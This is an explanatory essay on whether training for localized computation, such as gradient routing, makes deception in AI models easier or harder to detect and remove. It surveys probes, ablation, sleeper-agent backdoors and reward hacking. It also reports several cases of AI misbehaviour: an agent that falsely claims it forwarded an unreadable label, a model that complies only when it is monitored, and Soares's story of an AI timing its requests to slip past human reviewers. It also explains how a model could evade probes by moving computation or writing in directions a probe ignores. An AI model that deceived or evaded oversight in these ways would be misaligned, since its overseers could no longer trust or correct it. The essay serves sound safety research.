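# Could training for localized computation make deception easier or harder to hide?

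## What localized computation, deception and hiding mean

Computation for a given behaviour is localized when it takes place in a small, identifiable set of a neural network's parts. Ordinary training isn't designed to localize computation, but some newer methods are. Gradient routing uses the label on each piece of training data to decide which parts of the network may learn from it, and weight-sparse training limits the network to few internal connections. Interest in such methods comes partly from worry about deception, meaning behaviour that leads an overseer to a false belief contradicted by the model's own internal information. If the computation behind a deceptive answer were in one known place, an overseer could monitor that place or delete it. But the rest of the network might then contain less trace of the deception, and a check that examines only the rest could miss it.

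### The parts of a transformer

A neural network is a long calculation that uses adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. A large language model has billions of them. Training sets the parameters, which then stay the same for every input. The intermediate results are called activations, and they change with the input. The calculation runs through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the layers below.

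Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. This running vector is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, write out what one layer does to it. In words:

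stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

The attention output comes from several attention heads, which move information between tokens. A head might copy a name from the start of a sentence to the place where a later word needs it. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each token separately. It multiplies the vector by one table of weights, passes each number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second table. The numbers between the two multiplications are the MLP's neurons. Layers only add to the stream, so its content at any depth is the sum of the original input and the outputs of all earlier heads and MLPs. It therefore makes sense to ask what a single head or neuron contributed. A circuit is a subset of these components that together produce a particular behaviour.

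Training sets a model's parameters through small corrections. Developers run the model on an example, measure how far its output is from the desired one (the loss), and compute how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. These rates of change make up the gradient, and a gradient update shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss measures only the model's output. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) object in *Gradient Routing* that this neglects the network's internal mechanisms, and they think safety depends on those mechanisms.

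### Why one neuron does several jobs

Training that doesn't aim for localization often produces neurons that respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features (properties of the input that it tracks) than it has dimensions. Each feature is then a direction in activation space, and a single neuron contributes to many of these directions.

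*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. It gave a small network five features of unequal importance and two dimensions to represent them. When all the features were always present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Packing features this closely causes interference, because activating one feature also weakly activates its neighbours. This matters less when features are rare, because they seldom occur together. Interference is also easier to limit in larger spaces. Only *n* directions can be exactly perpendicular in *n* dimensions, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially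 with *n*.

Whether large language models work this way is less certain than the pentagon example suggests. Barez and colleagues class superposition in these models as a hypothesis, and they cite a result that neurons can represent several features even when the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. If the hypothesis holds, it matters for deception, because a behaviour that few training examples call for is a natural candidate for sharing neurons with others.

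### Three forms of localization

Localization comes in degrees. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) borrows a scale from neuroscience: a system shows some functional specialization if a function consistently uses only part of it, and is modular if that specialization is very pronounced. Ordinary language models are already somewhat localized. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six models on 46 tasks and found the 0.1% of MLP neurons that mattered most for each task. When they disrupted those neurons and tested the model on the other tasks, accuracy fell by 25.9% on tasks from the same domain (such as language or formal reasoning) and by 2.5% on tasks from other domains. The difference was much smaller for social reasoning, 7.9% against 2.0%.

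The word "localized" is also used for three different properties: a behaviour may depend on few units, on units that the developers knew in advance, or on units that do nothing else. Suppose a network with eight neurons scores loan applications for risk. Its one unwanted behaviour is that it understates the risk whenever the form contains a certain date. Three training runs could leave that behaviour in three different states.

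| Training run | Neurons behind the understatement | Chosen in advance? | Other work in those neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | No | Reading the applicant's income |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Yes | Reading income and debts |
| C | 1, 2, 4, 6, 7 | No | None |

Run A has only the first property. Deleting neuron 5 stops the understatement but also spoils the reading of income, and somebody has to find neuron 5 first. In run B, the developers know exactly what to delete, but deleting it removes more than half the network and most of its usefulness. In run C, deleting all five neurons would do no other damage, if anyone could find them. The number of neurons matters least for clean removal and more for inspecting the computation by hand.

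In real networks, too, computation can be concentrated in a few neurons that are not dedicated to one function. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that models keep near-normal performance as researchers mask critical neurons one by one, then collapse suddenly once enough are masked. These few neurons serve the whole model. Separating modules structurally does not guarantee that each will have its own function, either. In the small networks of *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021), modules specialized by function only when the structural separation between them was extreme.

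Whether a computation counts as localized can also depend on the choice of unit. Suppose one neuron carries *x* + *d* and another carries *x* − *d*, where *x* is the honest risk score and *d* is the understatement. Deleting either neuron damages both quantities. But half the sum of the two neurons is *x* and half the difference is *d*, so replacing both neurons with their average removes the understatement and leaves the honest score intact. The understatement is localized to a direction in the space of the two neurons' activations, even though neither neuron specializes in it. Directions are the natural unit in the residual stream anyway because, as Elhage and colleagues explain, nothing in the architecture makes the stream's individual coordinates special.

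Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, found this arrangement in networks trained on 11 simple cognitive tasks. They tested for double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs task A but spares task B, and damage to another part does the reverse. In one type of network, on a pair of unrelated tasks, the double dissociation score was 0.00 when they switched off neurons, 0.37 when they rotated the axes first, and 0.47 when they used a more flexible linear map. But they needed labelled trials of both tasks to find the right directions, and such labels are hard to get for deception.

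### Deception, and what it can hide from

The definition of deception above excludes honest mistakes, because in those the model's internal information agrees with what it says. Researchers define deception differently. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses on strategic deception, a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. The paper distinguishes this from two lower levels seen in animals. A stick insect deceives passively, by its shape. An opossum playing dead reacts to a threat, but by reflex. A poker player who bluffs acts because of what the opponent will then believe, and of the three examples only the bluff is strategic.

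*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of AI agents doing everyday office and shopping tasks, measures deception by comparing the agent's report with the record of what it saw and did, without considering intent. It counts false claims, omissions of known problems, and evasive wording. In one case, an agent had to forward a return-label email whose attachment was unreadable. It wrote a text file under the original filename, sent that, and told the user it had forwarded the printable label. Another agent admitted the failure, but the deceptive run scored higher for task completion.

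Deception of any of these kinds can escape notice in three ways. It can get past someone who reads the outputs, as the false report about the label would have done without the tool log. It can get past a monitor that reads activations, if the signal is faint or lies outside the activations the monitor reads. And it can survive an attempt at removal, if developers train the model until the behaviour stops but the mechanism stays in the weights. Cloud and colleagues cite several studies in which a tiny amount of fine-tuning (further training on a narrow set of examples) brought back abilities that unlearning had seemed to delete. They therefore distinguish a model that lacks the mechanism for a task from one that merely performs badly at it. A relearning test helps to tell the two apart by measuring how quickly the capability returns when the model is fine-tuned after removal.

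Localization does little to help someone who reads only the outputs, since a lie reads the same whether one neuron or a million produced it. Removing deception should be easier when developers know which units produce it and those units do nothing else. Localization could make monitoring easier or harder. If a monitor reads neurons 1 to 4 of the loan network, it covers three of the five neurons involved in the deception in run C and none in run A, even though run A has the least to remove. A monitor on neuron 5 would reverse the comparison.

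### Probes and their error rates

The commonest reader of activations is the linear probe. It takes the activation vector *x* at some layer, multiplies each entry by a learned weight, and adds up the results:

score = *w*·*x* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

If the score passes a threshold, the probe raises a flag. With weights (0.5, −1, 2) and activations (2, 1, 1.5), the score is 1 − 1 + 3 = 3, which passes a threshold of 2. Many versions add a constant to the score, which only shifts the threshold. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a typical design with a separate linear probe at each of six layers, between 30% and 90% of the way through the model. The probes are fitted to transcripts with and without falsehoods while the model stays frozen.

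The training examples determine what a probe learns. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) uses pairs of examples that differ only in whether the instruction before the model's reply is honest or dishonest. The reply is the same factual statement in both, so the probe learns to distinguish the two instructions. The last five tokens of the reply are excluded, so the probe cannot simply detect whether the finished statement is true.

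A lower threshold catches more deception but also flags more honest behaviour. The false-positive rate is the share of honest cases that the probe flags. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes the probe's performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive case scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

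A probe with a high AUROC can still miss most deceptive runs when the threshold allows few false positives. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe for false claims that reached an AUROC of 0.979. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 18.9% of the deceptive runs, or 7 out of 37. It caught 56.8% at a 2% rate and all of them at 5%. These false-positive rates are per turn of conversation, and the agents' runs averaged 16 turns. If false alarms were independent, a 1% rate per turn would flag about 15% of honest runs of that length. The probe also used activations from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed the transcripts, not from the Gemini models that had produced the runs. The result therefore shows that a false report leaves a detectable trace in a model that reads it, but not that a probe could detect the lie in the model that told it.

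### Ablation and activation patching

A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues point out that a layer can carry information left over from earlier processing that nothing downstream uses. Finding out what drives a behaviour requires intervention.

Ablation switches a component off by setting its activation to zero, to its average, or to a value from another input. If the behaviour disappears, the component contributed to it. In activation patching, which is more targeted, researchers run the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, such as an honest and a dishonest instruction. They copy one component's activation from the first run into the second and check whether the output changes to match the first run's. Repeating this for each component shows where in the model the difference matters.

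Both methods can mislead. Removing a component may change nothing because another component does the same work, so a null result does not show that the removed component was inactive. If removing a component impairs a behaviour, that does not show the component was dedicated to it, which is why the double dissociation test also checks which behaviours were spared. The circuits researchers recover this way are seldom complete. Barez and colleagues say a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

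### Stand-ins for the real thing

To test any of these tools on deception, researchers need reliably labeled examples of models being deceptive and honest. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody has a good supply of these, because labeling a behavior as strategic deception means making a claim about what the model believes and is trying to do. Most experiments therefore use something easier to label.

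The most popular substitute for natural deception is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The best-known cases are "sleeper agents", which *Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) describes as learning from direct demonstrations of deceptive behaviour tied to an artificial trigger. Researchers can use such a model to test whether safety training removes an existing deceptive policy, but not whether one would arise by itself. Backdoors may also be unusually easy to detect. Barez and colleagues report that a simple linear detector picked out triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 99%, though it was built only from question pairs such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" with the answers yes and no. *Curved Inference II* (2026) argues that training on a two-way trigger creates this clean boundary, and that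 deception which develops gradually would be unlikely to have one. That claim about natural deception is a conjecture, but it is a reasonable warning against reading too much into the 99% figure. Smith and colleagues add that a triggered model may be acting more by reflex, as an opossum does when it plays dead, than deceiving strategically, as a poker player does.

Researchers who try to remove knowledge or abilities from a model usually target hazardous knowledge, such as facts useful for making a weapon. Cloud and colleagues list "the capacity for deception" alongside it as something worth controlling inside a network. Hazardous facts concern particular subjects, so developers can label documents about them and hope to delete little else. But deception can be about anything, and it draws on abilities an honest model also needs, such as knowing the truth and anticipating how a listener will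 interpret a sentence. Deleting a body of facts successfully is therefore weak evidence that deception could be removed with as little damage to other abilities.

Reward hacking means earning high reward in training by a route the developers did not intend. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses the standard example of code that passes the tests the model can see but fails the hidden ones. This is closer to deception, because anyone who relies on the visible tests will wrongly believe the code works. But a model can learn to write such code without representing anyone's beliefs, and Smith and colleagues expect most current cases to be of this kind. They have a similar doubt about the instructed or role-played lies that many probes are trained on, since an actor speaking false lines is not trying to fool the audience.

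Mitrani Hadida and colleagues tried to produce something closer to scheming, their term for behaving as intended under supervision and pursuing other goals outside it. They gave the model Kimi K2.6 a strong goal of helping people, a habit of treating rules as means to an end, and knowledge of how oversight works, without showing it examples of deception. Then they rewarded it, always in monitored sessions, for following company policies that served users badly, such as pushing an expensive plan. Across three test environments, the average gap between its monitored and unmonitored compliance grew from 1–18% to 43–95%. In two of the three, a control model without the implanted traits showed no such gap after the same training. Because the researchers chose the traits, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce them.

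How far a finding about any stand-in carries over depends on whether different kinds of deception share mechanisms inside the model. Smith and colleagues expect the reflex kinds to have separate, purpose-built mechanisms. They suggest that the strategic kind might have no dedicated mechanism, and they illustrate this with chess. A program that searches through moves may often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to open another's line of attack. The search can produce these moves without any component that represents a discovered attack. Smith and colleagues do not think language models work quite that way, but the example shows that a behaviour can be regular and recognizable from outside without a dedicated component inside.

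## The case for, the case against, and the view that it depends

People who disagree about training for localization mostly disagree about whether deception has its own mechanism or comes from general problem-solving. If it has its own mechanism, developers can hope to concentrate it in one place and then monitor or delete it. If it comes from general problem-solving, they may concentrate something else and feel safer than they are. A third view is that the outcome depends on how developers train the model, especially on who picks the location and whether training rewards the model for avoiding detection. The premises of these arguments come from different people, most of whom were writing about something narrower, and several of the steps connecting the premises are inferences.

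### Why localization might help

Cloud and colleagues suggest that developers might get significant guarantees by controlling only the mechanisms behind a few safety-critical properties, such as the capacity for deception, while the rest of the network stays opaque. They think it is unnecessary to understand whole networks, which some researchers want to do by reverse engineering them or by designing them to be readable from the start. Their suggestion is a hope about where the method could lead, and none of their experiments involves deception.

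They also need a reason to prefer localization to the obvious alternative of penalizing deception whenever it appears. Alex Turner, who supervised the work of Cloud and colleagues, gave one in a talk in October 2024. A model that learns to help with machine-learning research may also learn to model human psychology, and so how to game the people it works for. Penalizing an ability on certain data can create an incentive to hide the ability in those situations rather than lose it. In the loan network, suppose auditors check only the forms from one city, and training penalizes each understatement they catch. Training could remove the understatement, or it could add a check for the city that switches the understatement off there. The auditors' figures would look the same either way. In an experiment by Cloud and colleagues, a small game-playing agent similarly avoided forbidden squares when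 the trainer could identify them and headed for nearby ones when the trainer could not.

Gradient routing does not change the reward. The unwanted behaviour develops as it otherwise would, but developers try to confine it to parameters that they set aside in advance and delete after training. Because training does not penalize the behaviour, it creates no pressure to disguise it. The method's developers compare this to a teacher who can catch only some of the cheating in a class. Punishing it at the midterm teaches students to cheat less visibly, which the teacher can avoid by waiting until the final to introduce countermeasures. However, a teacher who waits gives up a direct way of shaping behaviour, since punishing detected cheating also discourages it.

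Developers could remove the bad examples they have labelled from the training data, but Cloud and colleagues point out that labels are incomplete. They suggest that localization may also affect what a network learns from unlabelled examples, and they call this proposed effect absorption. Suppose the loan network's training data call for an understatement of 10 points whenever the date appears, and developers have labelled only half of those forms. On the labelled forms, only the designated neurons learn. Once those neurons supply 8 of the 10 points, the remaining error on an unlabelled form is only 2, because they run on that form too. If the loss is the squared error, the gradient is proportional to the remaining error, so the gradient pushing the other neurons to learn the understatement is a fifth of what it would have been. This example is favourable to localization because it assumes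 that the labelled and unlabelled forms call for the same computation.

Another drawback of leaving data out is that dangerous abilities overlap with useful ones. Much of the knowledge needed to build a biological weapon is ordinary biology. A filter that removed all of it would leave a model useless at biology, while a narrow filter might leave enough for the model to work out the rest. Cloud and colleagues hope that routing can isolate a smaller part of the knowledge. They acknowledge that removing an ability may unavoidably harm the abilities that overlap with it, and claim only that routing could plausibly make the tradeoff more efficient.

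If developers choose where a capability will be located before training, they also don't have to search for it afterwards. When researchers prune an ordinary model to remove a concept, the model can relearn it very quickly. Cloud and colleagues suggest that this may be because it is so hard to find the exact subnetwork for a task after training. Knowing the location in advance would also help with monitoring, because overseers would know that the model was using the capability if the designated module became strongly active. They could also restrict which users had access to the capability.

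Stephen Casper, who studies ways of diagnosing flaws in neural networks, gives a reason to think a deceptive model would contain something to find. For an engineer debugging a finished model, Casper argues, a treacherous model is one that fails because of a trigger that is hard to find during development and, probably, a substantial amount of internal circuitry. Suppose a model behaves well until it sees the factors of a number too large for its overseers to factor. They can't show it that input, but they can disturb the model's internal activations, which may set off the same circuitry.

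Casper's remark is a good argument for looking inside models. It supports training for localization less directly, because Casper was writing about models as they are, and a substantial amount of circuitry could still be spread across a model. Casper also accepted a reader's point that a deceptive AI might use its general model of the world gradually, without waiting for one specific trigger. Such an AI would presumably need less specialized circuitry.

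### Why localization might mislead

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, doubts that deception can be separated from the rest of an AI's thinking. Soares argued this in 2023 with a deliberately fanciful story. An AI plans experiments for a laboratory, and the staff review its instructions before carrying them out. Training has taught the AI to stop any line of thought that looks like the start of a deception, including thoughts about getting past the reviewers. The AI notices that long instructions lead to long delays and treats the delays as an obstacle. When it looks into the cause, its thoughts keep breaking off, because the cause is human review.

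The AI tries a method that has worked on other problems where it was stuck. It translates the situation into an abstract network of points and weighted links, a format it also uses for strategy games. Some points stand for members of staff, and the weights reflect how carefully each of them checks. A search through the network produces a plan to send a dozen or so small requests first and the long one on a particular weekday. The plan gets around the review, and the AI never has a thought that it was trained to recognize as deceptive.

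Soares argues that if an AI has objectives of its own, misleading its overseers may in fact serve those objectives, and a capable AI is good at finding and using such facts. The skills it uses to do so, such as simplifying a problem or looking at it from another angle, are each harmless, and developers can't train them away without making the AI far less capable. Training can therefore remove the forms of deception that people have recognized, but the AI can still get the same benefit by combining its skills in a new way. Soares adds that success with an immature model would be weak evidence that a more capable one won't deceive, because the more abstract ways to deceive become available only as the model becomes more capable.

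Soares was answering researchers who proposed to train models against visible deception, and gradient routing did not yet exist. Applying the argument to localization is therefore an inference, though a short one. If developers labeled deceptive episodes and routed them to designated parameters, those parameters would collect whatever is specific to recognizable deception. The skills of translating and searching would also develop on a vast number of honest examples, mostly in the rest of the network. Deleting the designated parameters would remove what they had collected but leave those skills. It might even remove the part that would have made a later deception recognizable to a probe.

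Soares sees two possible solutions. The first is to build an AI whose objectives deception would not actually serve. The second is to understand the AI's thinking well enough to notice when its harmless skills start to combine in deceptive ways, which Soares expects to take much more mastery than most people assume. Mark Xu, of the Alignment Research Center, asked why an AI whose direct route was blocked would turn to graph search and not to something far more mundane. Soares thought this was a fair question. The answer matters for localization because a mundane detour would probably be easier to label.

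Supporters of gradient routing have a partial reply, which is to remove knowledge that deception requires instead of deception itself. The AI in the story, for example, needed to know something about the staff. The method's developers imagine specialists such as a physics assistant that knows little about human society or its own situation. They concede that a highly capable model could work out the missing facts from its input, but argue that it would then be less effective at causing harm and easier to monitor. The AI in the story got quite far by studying patterns of delay, so the ignorance would have to be thorough. Such ignorance would also seriously handicap most assistants, whose job is to deal with people.

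A more practical objection is that developers can route only the misbehaviour that they or their monitors recognize, and deception succeeds when somebody fails to recognize it. The missing labels are therefore unlikely to be a random sample. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, which describes language models with removable modules for hazardous subjects, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) list such non-random label errors among their open questions. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) raise a similar problem for reward hacking in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, stating that their version of gradient routing fails to remove hacking if what the designated parameters learn from detected hacks does not generalize to undetected ones. Absorption is supposed to fill this gap, but they describe their evidence for it as weak.

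Deception is harder to label than either of those stand-ins, because the right label depends on what the model believes, which can change during training. A false sentence that was an honest mistake in the first week could be a lie by the third if the model has since learned that it is false.

Incomplete labels could also give overseers false assurance, though this too is an inference. Suppose a model deceives in ten ways and its overseers can recognize eight of them. They route examples of the eight to designated parameters, delete those parameters, and test the model for the same eight. It passes even if it still deceives in the other two ways. The model is no more deceptive than before, and probably less so, but the overseers now trust it more and may give it more freedom or stop monitoring it in other ways.

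Ward and colleagues describe a similar mistake with a different method. When they penalized the hacks their monitor could detect, the model switched to hacks the monitor could not detect, and someone relying on the monitor might have concluded that the model no longer hacked. Their routed model, however, showed almost no hacking of any kind after deletion. This result counts against the strongest form of the worry, at least for reward hacking in that setting.

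A test that did not depend on the original labels would give better assurance. The relearning test partly provides this for hazardous facts, but its results are harder to interpret for deception. A model with strong general skills might learn to deceive from a few examples even if no trace of the old mechanism remained, so quick relearning would not show that the mechanism had survived. Slow relearning would still suggest that it had been removed.

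Localization might also make deception harder to detect, even if the model isn't trying to hide it, because linear probes don't respond to changes in some directions. For example, a probe with weights (0.5, −1, 2) gives the activations (2, 1, 1.5) a score of 3. If a deceptive computation adds (2, 1, 0) to those activations, they become (4, 2, 1.5) and the score is 2 − 2 + 3, which is still 3. The probe would miss a signal in that direction however strong it was. A compact computation may have fewer chances to affect the score than one that writes in many directions over a long answer. This shows that a probe could miss a compact signal, but not how often real probes do. Developers who have chosen the location can easily address this by putting a probe on the designated neurons, but they can't do so if training has concentrated the computation somewhere that nobody picked.

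### Why it might depend on the training

The answer therefore depends a good deal on who chooses the location. Run C of the loan network had dedicated neurons that nobody had located, while run B had known neurons that were also used for other computations. Gradient routing is meant to produce neurons that are both known and dedicated. Methods that only push a network to use fewer connections don't specify the location, so they help overseers only if somebody can find the resulting circuit afterwards. Evidence that one kind of method works is thus weak evidence that the other does.

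The other condition is that training should not reward the model for escaping notice. Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." If a detector of bad thoughts feeds into the reward, training favours both fewer bad thoughts and bad thoughts that the detector misses. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that developers should train only on the model's final output, and never on what their tools reveal about how it got there, because they need those tools to find out when a model is misbehaving.

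Byrnes agrees with both of them about the straightforward way of training language models, but thinks that the human brain has found an exception. People feel good when they believe that a distant friend is happy. The brain's reward system must therefore respond to something inside the person's beliefs, much as a probe responds to activations. This doesn't directly corrupt the beliefs, according to Byrnes, because the brain learns beliefs and desires separately. In a simplified version, the appeal of a plan is a weighted sum of belief features:

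appeal = *u*·*b*

Here *b* is the list of belief features and *u* is the list of weights. The detector reads *b* and influences the reward, but the reward changes only *u*. The part of the brain that produces *b* learns from its prediction errors, so the reward does not directly train it to make *b* unreadable.

Byrnes later added that this protection is incomplete. If the system happens on a deceptive plan that the detector misses, reward learning will make that plan more frequent, even though reward learning would not have created it. Language models have no such division between beliefs and desires. A commenter on the post suggested that gradient routing might provide one, by letting rewards that depend on a detector update only the parameters responsible for desires. The commenter was unsure whether such parameters exist, or whether developers could create them without making the model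 less capable.

Others have tried to replace the flat prohibition with conditions. *The Most Forbidden Technique is not always forbidden*, a review from July 2026, distinguishes direct from indirect pressure to fool a detector. Pressure is direct when the gradient passes through the detector into the activations it reads, and indirect when training only reinforces outputs that happened to escape detection. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay from April 2026, also covers monitors that read a model's written chain of thought (CoT). It favours more openness to training on imperfect signs of good behaviour, but grants that such training partly selects for misbehaviour that is harder to see.

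None of these writers was mainly concerned with localized computation, but their distinction applies to it. Ward and colleagues use a monitor to decide which parameters learn from an example, and they leave the reward for that example unchanged, so the model gains nothing by evading the monitor. Suppose instead that developers put a probe on neurons 1 to 5 of the loan network and reduce the reward each time it raises a flag. If understatement still earns reward, training can preserve that reward and avoid the penalty by moving the understatement to neurons 6 and 7. Finding the designated neurons quiet would then prove very little, and overseers should expect false assurance under those conditions.

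Soares argues that the skills behind deception are too general to confine, and developers would still face that objection even if they chose the location and kept the monitor out of the reward. Any training after the deletion could also rebuild the behaviour elsewhere, so developers would have to be careful with it. Roland and colleagues say they don't yet know how best to train their modular models to follow instructions, a step that nearly every commercial model goes through.

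### The objection from cost

All this matters only if developers are willing to train models this way, and one reader of the gradient routing work doubted that they would be. The reader pointed out that researchers had tried modular training before, with neural module networks in 2016 and a method for learning tasks in sequence in 2020. Neither caught on, and the reader thought this was because a single combined model can share its parameters in whatever way works best. If localization makes models perform much worse, a company that adopts it will fall behind one that doesn't. The method's developers had also named excessive cost as the most likely reason the approach would fail.

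Earlier in the same exchange, they had explained why they doubted that developers could leave this work until after training. They suspected that a capability strongly reinforced by training becomes too deeply ingrained for any later procedure to remove without damaging the model's general performance, though they admitted that the evidence was still thin. If they are right, separating the capability during training could be worthwhile despite some drawbacks.

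Roland and colleagues have since addressed more directly the worry that localization would hurt performance or require too much training. In their models, which ranged from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, general performance stayed close to that of an ordinary model trained on all the data. A single training run also replaced several, because switching off different modules approximated models trained without data on a given subject. The work is preliminary, and Anthropic, which collaborated on it, has not applied it to its production models.

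In an online discussion, Jack Sanderson judged that gradient routing with partial labels was still well behind data filtering in its resistance to relearning, though as far as Sanderson knew, no one had tested the two in the same way. Sanderson argued that developers could use routing much more often, because labelling part of the data is far easier than filtering all of it.

The small penalty that Roland and colleagues measured may not carry over to deception. In their experiment with realistic hazardous subjects, each subject's text amounted to about 0.25% of the general text, and a subject that small can be left out of the shared parameters. But anticipating what a listener will think is useful almost everywhere in ordinary text, and such widely used skills benefit most from sharing parameters. If Soares is right, isolating the whole capacity for deception should carry a large penalty.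 A developer who managed it with only a small one would have some reason to suspect that the designated parameters held something narrower.

### The questions that divide the positions

The disagreement comes down to five questions that experiments can address, at least in part.

1. **Does deception have a location?** Casper expects a treacherous model to contain a good deal of dedicated circuitry, while Soares's argument suggests that there may be none to speak of. Ordinarily trained models are the place to look, since nobody has arranged their computation in advance.
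2. **Is deletion complete?** The case for localization needs absorption to work on misbehaviour that nobody labelled, and it needs the deleted capability to stay away when someone fine-tunes the model.
3. **Does imposed sparsity make circuits findable?** Where developers have not chosen the location, a smaller circuit helps only if researchers can identify it at reasonable cost and can tell that they have found all of it.
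4. **Do detectors see compact signals?** The arithmetic of probes allows a concentrated signal to go unnoticed, and it equally allows a well-placed probe to read one clearly. Only measurements on trained models can show which is more common.
5. **Does training reward concealment?** A monitor that affects the reward may teach a model to avoid it, and localization could then give that model somewhere to hide. Much depends on whether developers can use a monitor's verdicts during training without creating this pressure.

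## Whether deceptive behaviour has a location in ordinarily trained models

Researchers can read signs of deception from dozens of directions in a model's activations, yet switching off about 1% of a model's attention heads can stop it from lying when it is instructed to lie. These findings are compatible because a model can carry information about deception in many directions even if the behaviour depends on only a few of its parts. Both come from models that were not trained for localization, so they show what such training would have to change.

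### What a hundred directions can mean

Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, asked six language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to argue for right or wrong answers to multiple-choice questions on subjects such as law, nutrition and marketing. They treated arguments for wrong answers as deceptive, and trained linear probes on the final token's activations to distinguish the two kinds of argument. The probes were close to chance on the 1.5B models, reached 70–80% accuracy on the larger ordinary models, and passed 90% on a 7B model trained for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy peaked about two-thirds of the way through the layers.

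To count the directions that carried this information, they used iterative null-space projection:

1. Fit a linear probe that separates deceptive from honest examples.
2. Remove from every activation vector the part that lies along the probe's direction, so that this probe now gives every example the same score.
3. Fit a new probe to what remains.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than guessing. The number of rounds is the number of directions.

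If the probe has weights *w* and the activation vector is *h*, the second step replaces *h* with

*h*′ = *h* − (*w*·*h* / *w*·*w*) *w*

Boxo and colleagues found about 20 directions in a 3B model and nearly 100 in both the 7B reasoning model and the 14B model.

The 14B model doesn't necessarily have nearly 100 mechanisms for deception, as a network of two neurons illustrates. In this network, the first neuron carries *d* + *s* and the second carries *s*, where *d* is 1 when the model is deceptive and 0 when it is honest, and *s* is 1 for legal questions and 0 for all others. The four combinations of *d* and *s* are equally common. Only the first neuron receives any signal about deception.

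A probe with weights (1, −1) subtracts the second neuron from the first and recovers *d* exactly. Removing that direction leaves both neurons with their average, *s* + *d*/2. The average is 0 or 1 for honest answers and 0.5 or 1.5 for deceptive ones, so a second probe with a threshold of 0.25 still classifies three of the four cases correctly. The procedure has therefore counted two directions for a single signal that entered at one neuron. In a residual stream with thousands of correlated dimensions, it could keep finding directions for many rounds. Larger models also tend to have wider streams, which may explain part of the rise from 20 to nearly 100.

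A single mechanism can also have many effects. An argument for a wrong answer may be vaguer than an argument for a right one, or rely on different facts. By the final token, the residual stream could contain traces of all these differences, and a probe could use any of them.

A direction can be readable without influencing what the model does. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, describes four models in which probes could identify politically sensitive questions about China with 94–99% accuracy. One of the models answered 94% of a sample of such questions with propaganda, while another answered 88% of them accurately. All four had the information, but they used it differently. Frank also found that probes could reach 100% accuracy on arbitrarily shuffled labels, and that this problem showed up only when the probes were tested on an unseen category of question. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous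 and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports a similar gap for deception itself, where being able to detect it did not mean being able to control it.

Boxo and colleagues did not test whether removing the directions they found changed the models' answers, so their count is not a count of the places where deception happens. It does suggest that deleting one direction would not erase deception, since a probe could probably still read it from others. They also acknowledge that asking a model to argue for a wrong answer may not capture true deception.

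### Whether different lies share a direction

If every kind of lie used the same direction, one probe could detect them all. *Rift* (2026) tested whether probes transfer between subjects in a 1.5B model. A probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history, and the other combinations of subjects worked equally well. But the prompts that produced the lies shared a template, and *Rift* warns that the probe may have learned to recognize it instead of lying.

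In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) ran a harder test, in which the training and test lies differed in kind as well as subject. They trained probes on a general collection of honest and deceptive replies, including fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and tested them on four other situations. The table gives AUROC scores for their ordinary linear probe on a 24B model. The last column is for a probe trained on examples from the situation being tested, using activations from a follow-up question about whether the reply had been deceptive.

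| What the model lies about | General probe, 20% depth | General probe, 66% depth | Probe trained on the same situation, 66% depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, for example whether it is human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

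The high scores in the last column show that the model contained usable information about each kind of lie. The general probe mostly failed to detect it, and on the last kind it scored so far below chance that reversing its predictions would have given an AUROC of 0.87.

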